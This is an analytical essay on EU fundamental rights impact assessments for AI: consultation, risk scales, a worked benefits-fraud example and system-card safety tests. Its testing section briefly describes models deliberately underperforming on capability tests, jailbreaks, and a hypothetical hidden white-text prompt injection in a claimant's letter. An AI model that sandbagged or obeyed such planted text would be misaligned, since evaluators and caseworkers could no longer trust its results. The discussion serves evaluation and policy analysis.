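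The assessor's profession also influences which rights get attention. In the Catalan project, the organisation's data protection officer usually did the first analysis, and participants in the dropout case acknowledged that this perspective prioritises data protection. The combined template also favours data protection, with about 40 pages for the DPIA and five for the FRIA. Mantelero's 2026 guidance note, written for EU-funded research projects, has an annex with examples of how AI can affect different fundamental rights. These may help a data protection officer find rights that rarely come up in data protection work.

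### Consulting the people affected

The methods differ most over whether the team must talk to the people it has identified. CECU (2025) wants affected people to have real influence from the outset and assessments to be able to halt a deployment. The Danish Institute for Human Rights has long taken a similar position, and its toolbox for assessing business projects puts engagement with affected people at the centre of every phase.

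In December 2025 the Danish Institute for Human Rights and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*. According to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*, it is mainly for public authorities and other deployers of high-risk systems, and civil society organisations contributed to it. In its introduction to the guide, ECNL calls the temptation to reduce the assessment to a simple checklist "inherently dangerous".

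Stakeholder engagement is one of HUDERIA's four components, but the team decides how much is appropriate. The team works out who is affected and who is most vulnerable, and considers how its members' backgrounds may limit what they notice. It then sets a goal for the engagement and chooses a format, such as interviews or a workshop. IAMA is mainly a guide for discussions inside a public body. It lists who should join each discussion, and the list includes interest groups and citizens' panels as well as lawyers and data scientists.

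Mantelero and colleagues treat consultation as optional. They write that involving relevant stakeholders may help in judging likelihood and severity, but they regard the FRIA as an expert assessment that a layperson cannot carry out. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025, a voluntary guide to assessing the effects of AI systems, covers identifying interested parties but largely leaves the organisation to decide whom to consult.

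The process in the Catalan project had four rounds and involved only experts. The organisation's own specialist made a first analysis, then discussed it with a FRIA expert. Specialists from all the participating organisations then discussed it as a group, and the organisation's experts made a final review. This helps to explain why experienced people could finish a first round in two or three meetings of three hours each. In the dropout case, the entry on procedures for assessing effects on rights, including stakeholder participation, is marked "not applicable".

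The team originally planned to give students their own view of the dashboard, but removed it because a red label might cause stress or anxiety. It may well do so, but many students might still prefer to know, and the universities could have found out by asking a few dozen of them. A student who never sees her label also can't notice that it is based on a mistake unless she thinks to request her data.

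Much of what the experts need to know is not legal, and consulting the people affected can help them learn it. For example, they need to know how long a family can manage without the payment, whether people understand the letter, and whether a claimant who receives one stops applying for other benefits. There are still serious arguments against making consultation compulsory. It takes time and money, the people who volunteer may not speak for the rest, and even a majority cannot sign away a minority's rights. A benefits office might also worry about revealing how it looks for fraud. These are good reasons not to let a consultation decide the outcome, but weaker reasons to skip it. The office could interview twenty people whose payments it stopped by mistake last year without telling them anything about the ranking.

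Past complaints and interviews may be enough when a use of AI has minor, familiar effects. But when a mistake could leave someone unable to pay her rent, an assessment without consultation relies on guesses that the office could easily have checked.

Informing people about a system differs from consulting them. In the second Catalan case, a company wanted to rank its employees by their suitability for vacancies. It informed staff and workers' representatives of the system's purpose, logic and consequences, in line with labour and data protection law, but the published case does not describe any change the employees requested.

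### Effects and safeguards

The team now considers one right at a time and works out how the use of the system could harm it. In the Catalan method, the team judges how likely the harm is, how many of the people concerned are exposed to it, how serious it would be and how hard it would be to undo. It combines the four judgements into one rating, from low to very high. The team judges likelihood mostly from past cases and scenarios, and relies more on case law to judge seriousness.

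Mantelero and colleagues rule out an overall score for the system. In their example, a system with a small effect on data protection and a large effect on freedom of expression does not have a medium effect on rights, because the one cannot compensate for the other. The universities therefore rated each right separately:

| Right | Possible harm | Level before safeguards | Main safeguards | Level after |
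|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Predictions miss circumstances that matter for small groups of students | Medium | Score only supports the tutor's judgement; students do not see it | Low |
| Private and family life | Constant monitoring; the platform brings together records that were separate | Medium | Limited access to individual profiles; no use of students' messages | Medium |
| Data protection | Inaccurate profiling based on large amounts of data | Medium | Full access for tutors, class totals for teachers | Medium |
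| Non-discrimination | The platform repeats past bias in the records | Medium | Regular checks of the data, the profiling criteria and the model | Medium |

After the safeguards, the overall level fell only for dignity. The team judged harm to the other three rights to be less likely, but not by enough to change their overall levels. The participants found estimating the effect of the safeguards one of the hardest parts of the work. They were still designing the platform, and the published ratings rest on judgement, with no error rates for different groups of students. The safeguards against discrimination are also all checks, which protect students only if someone acts on the findings.

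The changes to the dashboard are more impressive. It would have shown teachers a prediction for each student, but the team limited it to class totals so that teachers would not unconsciously stigmatise weaker students. This could make a real difference to a student, but it does not change the model or its test results.

Safeguards can also conflict with each other. The team noticed that the platform had no information about events such as the death of a close relative, which can ruin a student's marks for a term. It advised looking at each student's circumstances individually and considering whether to add such events to the model. Adding them might make the predictions fairer, but the universities would then have to collect and store information about bereavements.

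In the third Catalan case, the risk ratings depended partly on where the tool would be used. Researchers planned to train it on scans and records from 5,000 cancer patients in ten European countries, then test it in Asia, Africa and South America as well. They rated the risk of discrimination as very high because ethnic differences might affect how accurately the images were interpreted. They also rated harm to health as more likely for patients outside Europe than within it. Their main safeguard against discrimination was to widen the training data. Unlike the dashboard changes, this changes the model, so a model-level test could show whether it worked.

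Under HUDERIA, the team should first try to avoid a harm, then reduce it, then restore people to their earlier position, and compensate them only if none of these is possible. For the benefits office, continuing to pay claimants during a review would rank above paying them back later.

Since October 2026, organisations have been able to do the Catalan calculations with a free desktop program from the authority. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, describes six steps, from describing the system to calculating the remaining risk, after which the result can be exported as a PDF or Word file. The program runs on the organisation's own computer and makes no remote connections, so a company can enter confidential details. It saves work on the forms but cannot check the quality of the answers, and the authority points out that the results depend on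 the information and assessments the organisation enters.

### The decision and what follows it

Once the risks have been rated and safeguards chosen, someone has to decide whether to go ahead. The Catalan template has surprisingly little on this decision. Mantelero and colleagues describe rounds of assessment and redesign that continue until the remaining risk is acceptable. The template ends with a table of remaining risks, but has no entry for a decision to stop or for the name of the person who decided. The dropout case ends with three rights at medium risk and some lessons from the exercise, so readers cannot tell whether anyone accepted those risks or on what grounds.

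ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on who is responsible for an assessment, when to repeat it, which uses an organisation should treat as sensitive or restricted, and how to approve the result. For a large organisation with dozens of systems, such rules may help more than a better questionnaire, because they stop a project team from approving its own work. But the standard covers benefits and harms to individuals and society in general, and does not follow the legal test for interference with a right. A benefits office could follow it carefully and still not establish whether it had the legal power to profile claimants.

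Mantelero's guidance note for EU-funded research provides one questionnaire for the researchers and another for the outside ethics reviewers who examine their proposal. The reviewers have no stake in the project and can ask why a right is missing from the list. The note creates no new obligations, but the same arrangement would suit a benefits office. At the least, the official who signs the decision should have a budget that does not depend on the savings. That official might approve the tool, approve it on condition that payments continue during reviews, or choose the income check instead.

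After the launch, the team compares its predictions with what happens. In the Catalan method, it repeats the assessment when the technology, the social setting or the context of use changes. The universities planned periodic checks for discrimination but published no dates and named nobody to carry them out. The results will also be hard to interpret. If a tutor helps a student with a red label and she stays, the platform's prediction will look wrong, even though the system did what the universities wanted. To distinguish such cases from real errors, the universities would have to record which students received help, and preferably compare them with similar students who did not.

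The benefits office learns whether a flag was right only when a caseworker investigates, and it rarely investigates anyone the tool did not flag. Checking a small random sample of unflagged claimants each month would show what the tool misses. These checks would also interfere with the privacy of people nobody suspects of anything, so the office would have to include them in its revised assessment.

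## Can harm to a fundamental right be measured?

A rights assessment produces ratings such as "medium" or "very high", and the AI Act appears to call for similar ratings. Article 3 defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The definition comes from engineering, where the harms are mostly injuries and breakdowns. Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the Act also applies this definition to fundamental rights, where "probability", "severity" and "combination" can each mean several things. They found no official method for calculating this risk, either in the Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the Act or in its later guidelines. In 2021 the Commission said it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

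### Rights as limits on action

Some legal scholars think it is a mistake to try to measure harm to a fundamental right, because a right marks a limit on what others may do to a person. In their view, crossing that limit without justification is a serious wrong, even if it was unlikely or affected only a few people. If a benefits office unlawfully stops one woman's payments, it can't defend itself by showing that it treated everyone else properly, but a risk calculation allows that kind of offsetting.

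Measurement also favours harms that are easy to quantify. Malgieri and Santos argue that assessors who look for measurable damage end up focusing on financial and medical harm. If a caseworker reads a claimant's bank statements without the legal power to do so, the claimant may lose no money and stay healthy, so an assessment of damage would record no effect. The EU's Court of Justice takes a broader view of damage. The same article cites a 2024 judgment in which the Court accepted that fear of misuse of one's personal data can itself be damage, and another in which it held that physical injury is not by its nature more serious than non-physical harm.

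The strict view is hard to apply in practice, though, because an assessor who can ask only whether someone has violated a right has nothing to grade before the system is in use. Malgieri and Santos therefore grade the interference with the right instead of the violation. They can cite court rulings in support, such as *Google Spain* (2014), in which the Court of Justice held that a search engine's economic interest alone could not justify an interference as potentially serious as the one in that case.

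This view seems better because the final balancing step of the proportionality test depends on how serious the interference is. The objection still rules out some uses of the grades, such as letting a benefit to many people offset a wrong to one person, or treating a low grade as a reason not to justify the interference.

Malgieri and Santos also discuss a compromise in which clear violations are forbidden and the term "risk" applies only to borderline cases, where nobody knows how a court would rule. "Probability" would then mean the chance that a practice turns out to be unlawful. They object that an assessor would have little to judge by except resemblance to clear cases, and people disagree about which cases are clear. But the compromise does separate uncertainty about what will happen from uncertainty about whether it is lawful, which a single likelihood rating combines. For example,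 an office can be certain that it will flag some people by mistake but unsure whether the law allows it to stop their payments.

### Expected risk and its blind spot

The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them for each possible harm and add up the results:

Expected risk = P(E₁) × s(E₁) + P(E₂) × s(E₂) + …

Each E is a harmful event, P(E) is its probability and s(E) is its severity. The result is an average severity, with each harm weighted by its probability. A 10% chance of a harm with severity 10 adds 1 to the total. A one-in-100,000 chance of a harm with severity 10,000 adds only 0.1, although that harm is a thousand times as severe. Gil Gasiola and colleagues call this a blind spot, because a system that very rarely causes terrible harm can be rated as minimal risk.

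The formula also needs a unit for severity, usually money. Courts sometimes put a price on a right. In *Bindl*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred. But suppose an assessor values an hour of a claimant's time at €15 and an eviction at €10,000. If 2,000 people each spend an hour answering an unnecessary letter, the cost is €30,000. Two evictions cost €20,000, so the letters appear to be the bigger problem. Pricing an eviction at €50,000 reverses the result. No market supplies the right figure, so the result largely depends on the price the assessor chooses.

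Gil Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act does not rely on expected risk. It bans the police from using live facial recognition and similar identification in public places, with some exceptions, however small the chance of harm on a given day. They read the Act as "severity-first", meaning that an assessor starts with how grave a harm would be and estimates its probability only if it is grave enough. The order matters because an office that starts by discarding every harm with a probability below 1% will never consider an eviction with a probability of 0.1%, while one that starts by discarding trivial harms will keep the eviction and drop the wasted hour. Malgieri and Santos also put severity first, for the more basic reason that an assessor has to know what the interference is before estimating how often it will happen.

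The evidence from the Act is suggestive but not conclusive. Article 3 does not give an order, and lawmakers may have banned live facial recognition because they thought the harm both grave and common. The Act's treatment of emotion recognition at work is a further complication, which Gil Gasiola and colleagues discuss. The Act bans the practice but permits it for medical or safety reasons, although the system analyses the worker's face in both cases. They conclude that lawmakers weighed the harm against the purpose of the use, and then against the burden that regulation puts on companies and public bodies.

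That is a plausible account of how a legislature sorts whole classes of systems, but it would be a poor guide for a benefits office assessing its own tool. The office would then weigh its own paperwork against the claimant's rent. Gil Gasiola and colleagues limit this weighing by holding that harm to the core of a right always outweighs the purpose of the system. Even so, they would move such a system from the banned class to the regulated one if the probability of that harm were very low.

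### Ordered scales

Mantelero still compares risks but does not use numbers. The method groups the same four judgements as the Catalan method into likelihood (probability and exposure) and severity (gravity and reversibility). Each judgement has four levels, so an undecided assessor cannot choose a middle option. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, Mantelero's May 2026 guidance note for EU-funded researchers uses the same four levels, keeps the rights separate and gives no numerical score.

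Avoiding numbers may look like squeamishness, but there is a sound mathematical reason for it. The four levels form an ordinal scale. "High" is worse than "medium", but nothing in the scale indicates how much worse. An assessor who numbers the levels from 1 to 4 and multiplies them has assumed that the steps are equal. Numbering the severity levels 1, 2, 10 and 100 preserves their order just as well, and can reverse the ranking of two harms:

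| Harm | Likelihood | Severity | Product if severity runs 1, 2, 3, 4 | Product if severity runs 1, 2, 10, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction after a stopped payment | Low (1) | Very high | 4 | 100 |
| Distress at an accusing letter | High (3) | Medium | 6 | 6 |

Mantelero combines the levels with a matrix, which gives a result for each pair of levels. Someone who fills it in so that "low likelihood, very high severity" becomes "medium" makes the same trade-off as someone who multiplies the two. But readers can see and dispute that trade-off much more easily in a matrix than in a formula.

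Ordered scales are also coarse. If an office reduces the number of people it wrongly flags from 2,000 a year to 1,200, the rating may well stay the same. It would be sensible to record the counts next to the ratings.

The rule against averaging across rights matters more than the number of levels. Mantelero criticizes the scoring in the Canadian, Dutch and Council of Europe methods, and Canada's questionnaire illustrates the problem. Answers about the project, the data, the decision and the possible effects on people earn points, and the total determines how strict the safeguards must be. A department can therefore offset a bad answer about reversibility with good answers to other questions. It can also deduct 15% from the total if it scores well enough on its planned safeguards.

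The scales differ in where they count the number of people affected. The UN's principles for business and Malgieri and Santos treat it as part of severity, while Mantelero puts it under likelihood, as exposure. The difference matters if an assessor considers severity first, but not if she considers everything together. Suppose a tool regularly cuts off payments to the four claimants in a town who use a particular sign-language service. If the number of people counts towards severity, the assessor might discard the harm at the start because it affects only four. Under Mantelero's arrangement the harm is still rated grave, which fits better with the idea that each of the four has a right of her own.

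### What makes an interference severe

Many methods define severity with synonyms such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude". Malgieri and Santos criticize this and propose more concrete criteria, which they divide into legal rules, people's perceptions and practical consequences. Assessors rate each criterion as low, medium or high and then judge the case as a whole, without a formula.

The first legal criterion is whether the law itself ranks some breaches as more serious than others. For example, EU data protection law sets a maximum fine of €10 million or 2% of turnover for breaches of mainly organisational duties, and twice as much for breaches of basic principles or of people's rights. Other legal criteria include how long the breach lasts, whether it is reversible and whether the person depends on the organisation responsible, as a claimant depends on a benefits office. For perceptions,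 assessors would look at how society, the affected group and the individuals themselves regard the interference. The consequences include lost money and time, damage to health or relationships, and missed opportunities such as a job or a place on a course.

Malgieri and Santos acknowledge weaknesses in these criteria. Counting broken rules can exaggerate a single failing. A company that doesn't tell customers they can withdraw their consent breaches at least four provisions of data protection law, all for the same reason. Perceptions may be wrong in either direction. For example, people can feel safe on a platform that promises to anonymise their data but does so badly. Counting victims can also hide who they are. In an example from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, a product harms five people in every hundred in three different ways, and each time the five are women who defend human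 rights.

These criteria give a benefits office much more to investigate than the word "gravity" does, but two assessors could still disagree. One might rate a two-month loss of income as high because of the hardship, and another as medium because the office repays the money. The article includes no test of how often assessors differ.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a city pays benefits to 50,000 people and overpays 1,000 of them. A tool scores every claimant each month, and over a year it flags 2,500 different people for a fraud check, including 500 of the 1,000 overpaid claimants.

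| | Overpaid | Correctly paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 47,000 | 47,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 49,000 | 50,000 |

The tool classifies 47,500 of the 50,000 people correctly, so the vendor can truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. But a tool that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate, because it would be wrong only about the 1,000 overpaid claimants. Accuracy is a poor guide when what the tool looks for is rare. The share of flags that are correct is more informative. It is 20%, ten times the 2% expected from drawing names at random, but four out of five people the tool flags have done nothing wrong.

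The tool also wrongly flags non-citizens more often than citizens. It flags 784 of the 9,800 correctly paid non-citizens (8%) and 1,216 of the 39,200 correctly paid citizens (3.1%). Non-citizens make up a fifth of the correctly paid claimants but receive 39% of the wrong flags. At the citizens' rate, the tool would have wrongly flagged 304 non-citizens.

A correctly paid claimant has about a 4.1% chance of a wrong flag in a year. If each year is independent of the others, her chance of at least one wrong flag over five years is 1 − (1 − 0.041)⁵, or about 19%. Independence is doubtful, because whatever led the tool to flag her this year will probably still be in her file next year. At the other extreme, if the tool wrongly flagged the same 2,000 people every year, only 4.1% of correctly paid claimants would get a wrong flag over the five years, but each of them would get five. The five-year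 average would hardly reveal this repetition, which a claimant investigated five times could reasonably consider the most important fact about the tool.

None of these figures depends on what the city does after a flag. Suppose it either sends a letter asking for a recent payslip and keeps paying, or stops the payment for the two months that a review takes. One defensible set of severity ratings would be:

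| Right | The city sends a letter | The city stops payment for two months |
|---|---|---|
| Social security | Low: the money keeps coming | Very high: some claimants have no other income |
| Private life | Medium: the tool profiles all 50,000 claimants | High: a flagged claimant may also have to explain her finances to a landlord or relatives |
| Non-discrimination | Medium: non-citizens get unnecessary letters 2.6 times as often | Very high: non-citizens wrongly lose their income 2.6 times as often |
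| Effective remedy | Low: she can answer before anything happens | High: she may win her appeal after the rent is due |

The letter itself can cause harm. If it threatens prosecution, or is in a language the claimant reads poorly, she may give up a benefit she is entitled to. The city would then have to raise its rating for the right to social security, even though it never stopped a payment.

### Choosing the convenient definition

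An office that wanted a low rating for the version with stopped payments could get one quite easily, without falsifying anything. Gil Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever definition of risk suits the organisation that applies it. Much depends on the event whose probability the office reports. All of these figures describe the same tool:

| Event | Probability |
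|---|---|
| One monthly score leads to a wrong flag for a correctly paid claimant | 0.3% |
| A correctly paid claimant gets a wrong flag in a year | 4.1% |
| A correctly paid non-citizen gets a wrong flag in a year | 8% |
| A correctly paid claimant gets a wrong flag within five years, if years are independent | 19% |
| A given flag is wrong | 80% |
| The tool wrongly flags at least one person in a year | Practically 100% |

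An assessor could rate the likelihood "low" based on the first row or "very high" based on the last. If the severity is very high, a matrix might then produce a medium risk in the first case and a very high risk in the second. The last row deserves more attention in a FRIA than it would usually get, because the city knows in advance that it will mistakenly stop the payments of about 2,000 people every year. The FRIA assesses the whole policy, so the harm should not be called unlikely just because it will probably not happen to any one claimant.

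The estimated harm also depends on how an assessor handles missing data. Suppose the city stops 100 payments in a pilot and nobody is evicted. An assessor who uses only the observed rate will put the probability of eviction at zero, and multiplying that by severity gives zero, however severe eviction is. A Bayesian assessor starts from an assumption about the rate and updates it with the data. If the starting assumption is that every rate is equally likely, the estimate is about 1%, or 20 evictions a year among the 2,000 people wrongly flagged. A cautious assessor might use the upper 95% confidence limit, about 3%, or 60 evictions. The pilot is consistent with all three estimates. As Gil Gasiola and colleagues observe, relying on the observed rate alone rewards an organisation for collecting little data.

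The definition of severity is just as easy to exploit. The city can report almost no harm if it counts only permanent financial loss and eventually repays everyone it wrongly cut off.

Gil Gasiola and colleagues worry most about providers who use such choices to keep a system out of the high-risk category. A provider can't do that with this tool because it profiles people. But the provider still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the city still describes the risks in its own FRIA. The researchers recommend requiring estimates under several definitions, since no single one is right for every purpose. For a benefits tool, it would help a great deal if the form just required the number of people wrongly flagged each year, broken down by group, and a description of what happens to them. An office that considered the number tolerable would then have to argue that openly.

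### Applying the proportionality test

Even complete and honest ratings don't settle whether using a tool is lawful. A tool with excellent ratings is still unlawful if the city has no legal basis for using it. If the city has a legal basis, this tool would probably meet the tests of legitimate aim and suitability. Claimants can appeal, so the essence of their right to a remedy seems to be preserved, although a court might disagree if appeals take so long that people lose their homes first.

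Ratings help least in judging necessity, which requires comparing options, because a rating describes only one. Suppose the city could compare declared income with tax records, write to 800 people and find 480 of the 1,000 overpaid claimants. The tool finds 20 more, but only by profiling everyone and flagging an extra 1,700 people. The version of the tool with letters might be rated low or medium for every right and still fail the necessity test, since a milder measure finds nearly as many overpaid claimants. The city could reply that the 20 extra cases matter, perhaps because they involve large sums. A court would then have to decide whether the milder measure is effective enough.

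The city would also have to justify the difference between 8% and 3.1%, whatever the rating for non-discrimination. It would have to explain which data produce the gap and whether it could find as many overpayments without those data. If non-citizens more often have irregular hours, and the tool treats every change in income as suspicious, the city might be able to remove much of the gap by changing that feature and still find nearly as many overpayments, but a rating of "medium" does not show whether anyone tried this.

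Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, propose a method that doesn't use scales. Assessors describe how a system might be used, from general scenarios down to specific ones, and identify the legal duties and rights each scenario engages. Where rights conflict, they use proportionality to decide which takes priority. Each conclusion is "defeasible", meaning that it holds until a new fact overturns it. For example, the city might conclude that its letters are proportionate, then have to withdraw that conclusion when interviews show that frightened claimants are giving up their benefits. This method is closer to how lawyers reason, and it makes the reasons easier to check than a coloured box does, but it demands more legal skill than most benefits offices have. Ferrigno and colleagues present it as conceptual groundwork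 for a later formal model.

The remaining step is the balance, where it is most tempting to use numbers. Suppose a full benefit is €800 a month and the average overpayment is €100 a month. If the city keeps paying everyone during the two-month reviews, it loses another €100,000 to the 500 people it is overpaying, some of which it can recover later. If it stops the payments, it withholds €3.2 million from 2,000 people who are entitled to it. On these figures, stopping the payments looks indefensible, and a court would probably agree.

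Now suppose a much better tool wrongly flags only 50 people a year and still finds the same 500. The city would withhold €80,000 from people entitled to it, less than the €100,000 it would otherwise overpay, so by that arithmetic stopping the payments is now the better policy. But each of the 50 would still go two months without an income so that the city could avoid a loss it could mostly recover by deducting it from later payments, and a court would want the city to justify that.

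## What do model-level safety tests examine, and how does a rights assessment differ?

Testers can check a fraud-ranking tool against old case files. General-purpose models are harder to test because nobody can list everything people will ask them to do. Their developers run many separate tests, each for one kind of failure, and publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Several of these tests are relevant to fundamental rights, although developers designed most of them for other dangers.

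### How the tests work

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Some are exam questions, and others are trials with people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from one trial of Mythos 5.2, a model released in November 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Participants had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help. On one task, 13 of 16 said they could not have finished in time without the model, and on another, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, but no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's next threshold for biological danger. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but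 wants to know what score would have changed it.

A capability test can easily make a model look safer than it is, because the tester may give up too early or the model may deliberately perform badly. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask developers to match the effort of a realistic attacker, if necessary by retraining the model or giving it extra tools. Testers sometimes use a version with fewer safeguards for the same reason. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes using a variant with reduced safety training to test how well the model could run a covert influence campaign.

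Adversarial tests check whether users or attackers can get around a model's safeguards. In a jailbreak, the user looks for wording that gets the model to do something it normally refuses, often over several turns of conversation. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material the model will read. If a benefits office used a language model to summarise files, an applicant could use white text in an uploaded letter to tell the model to describe the claim as urgent. Testers try many attacks of both kinds and count how many succeed.

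Refusal tests have to measure both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses legitimate ones. A model should refuse to help a man track his former wife's phone, but it should explain fraud law to a claimant accused of fraud. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests. When the company tested it as an agent on computer security tasks, the model helped with legitimate and ambiguous tasks more often than any other model compared, but it also refused malicious tasks least often. Results also depend on the instructions a product adds to the model. In a September 2026 card, Anthropic reported that the safety instructions it adds on its own website improved the responses of another model, Mythos 5.1. A benefits office that buys access to the model and writes its own instructions may get different behaviour.

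Honesty tests check whether a model invents facts or misleads its user about what it has done. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which the search tool is broken and the honest response is to admit that the search failed. A caseworker who asks a model about the rules for a disability benefit depends on this honesty.

Bias benchmarks are closest to the right to non-discrimination. One of the best known is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which researchers at New York University published in 2022. It has about 58,000 multiple-choice questions in English, based on stereotypes common in the United States. An invented item in the same format might begin like this:

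> Two men were waiting at a benefits office. One was born in Poland and the other in the Netherlands. Which of them had hidden his income?

The model can choose the man born in Poland, the man born in the Netherlands, or "not enough information", which is the right answer. The testers then add a sentence that gives the answer, such as "The man born in the Netherlands had not told the office about his second job", and ask again. If the model still names the man born in Poland, a stereotype has overridden the text. The testers also swap the two men and ask who had declared everything, so that a model can't do well by always naming the same person.

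Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions of the first kind, without the extra sentence. It correctly chooses "not enough information" 950 times. In the other 50 answers it names somebody, following the stereotype 40 times and going against it 10 times. BBQ's bias score is then:

Lean when the model names somebody = 2 × (40 ÷ 50) − 1 = 0.6

Bias score = (1 − 0.95) × 0.6 = 0.03

The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no lean either way. This model scores only 0.03 because it rarely guesses, although four out of five of its guesses follow the stereotype. A developer could fairly report that as a good result. But a benefits office would ask a model to summarize a file, and would hardly ever ask it which of two men is a liar. A BBQ score doesn't measure what the model leaves out of the summary or what the caseworker does next.

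### Which rights-related tests appear in system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI both published several system cards in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's list of tests comes closer to a list of rights:

| Right or interest | Tests in Anthropic's cards | Tests in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | BBQ | None in the headings of the first nine chapters |
| Privacy | Responses to requests for help with tracking and surveillance | None in the headings of the first nine chapters |
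| Protection of children | Child safety conversations | Responses to users under 18 |
| Health | Suicide, self-harm and disordered eating | General health questions, simulated mental health conversations |
| Free elections and political opinion | Election integrity, political even-handedness | None in the headings of the first nine chapters |

The even-handedness test compares the model's answers to requests from opposing political sides. Anthropic wants both sides to get the same depth, engagement and quality of analysis (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). BBQ and the two political tests make up the bias and integrity section of a mid-2026 Anthropic card.

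For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported slightly more even-handed answers than for the previous model, and similar results on child safety and mental health. In longer conversations, the model did worse than its predecessor on tracking and surveillance. That result matters to people who never use the model, since a user could try to track them. Refusal tests therefore cover some people other than the user, but only as potential victims of a malicious user. A test of whether the model refuses bad requests is irrelevant to the case of a benefits claimant whose caseworker has permission to use the model and means no harm.

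The headings give an idea of OpenAI's priorities, although the chapter on challenging prompts could include tests of bias or privacy, which have no headings of their own. The chapter on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning is 28 pages long, the one on alignment (whether the model does what its developers intend) is 23, and the one on health is two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October card for two other models, has similar headings on safety. The November card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), begins its assessment of the model with biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities.

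This emphasis is reasonable for a model that might help with a cyberattack on a hospital, but it leaves a benefits office with little to put in the risk section of its FRIA. Some rights would also be missing from any system card. It is hard to imagine testing a model for its effect on the right to an effective remedy, for example, because the remedy is an appeals procedure that the developer has never seen.

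### The Code of Practice and its four named risks

EU law influences which tests the largest developers run. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which come with those models' capabilities and can spread widely through products built on them. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. The code is voluntary, as Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes, and providers may show compliance in other ways.

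Every provider that signs the Code's safety chapter must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Fundamental rights are not one of the four, though the entry on manipulation mentions them. They come in through a separate procedure, in which the provider has to draw up its own list of possible risks. Samwald and colleagues name fundamental rights as one of five types to consider, with non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression among the examples. The provider then keeps only the risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. For each risk it keeps, but not for those it drops, it must run model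 evaluations, estimate the risk, set criteria for what is acceptable and decide whether to go ahead with the model.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model writes less favourable summaries of files when the claimant has a foreign name, and that its older, weaker models did the same. The fault could affect people in thousands of offices. The Code lists discriminatory bias as a possible *source* of systemic risk, so the developer has to consider it. But the developer could then argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, and take it no further.

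Civil society groups objected to this approach while the Code was still a draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, made the most detailed case. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT argues that the third draft, by listing rights among optional risks, let companies decide whether and how far to assess them. CDT thinks the drafters should have considered how widely a model is used as well as whether its risks are new, because a widely used model amplifies old harms such as discrimination. It also cites research on African American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society participants add that the Code would be unfit as a template for later technical standards if it included rights only "on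 an informational basis".

The drafters' condition has a basis in Article 3 of the Act, which defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. The dialect research suggests that some discrimination would meet this condition, but prejudice that increases with model size is not necessarily specific to the most advanced models. CDT's argument is stronger on the law's purpose, since the same definition mentions fundamental rights and a recital lists bias and discrimination among the risks of these models.

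The drafters' other reason was that other laws, including the AI Act's own rules for systems, deal better with risks to rights. CDT replies that those laws have gaps where a general-purpose model causes the problem. A product built on the model may not be high-risk, or its deployer may not need a FRIA. The product's provider has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce, and it usually cannot redesign somebody else's model. The Digital Services Act requires assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The point about redesign seems the most serious, because it concerns who can fix the fault and not only who must complete an assessment.

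The final Code improved on the third draft. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says it expects providers to identify other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, in addition to the four they must always assess. Considering rights is therefore no longer purely optional, but the provider still decides which risks meet the conditions and has a commercial interest in keeping the list short.

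According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from November in which researchers, campaign groups and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to be able to verify evaluation results. An official who wanted to question the omission of discrimination from a list of risks would need much the same ability, because the developer holds most of the evidence.

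### What developers and outsiders evaluate

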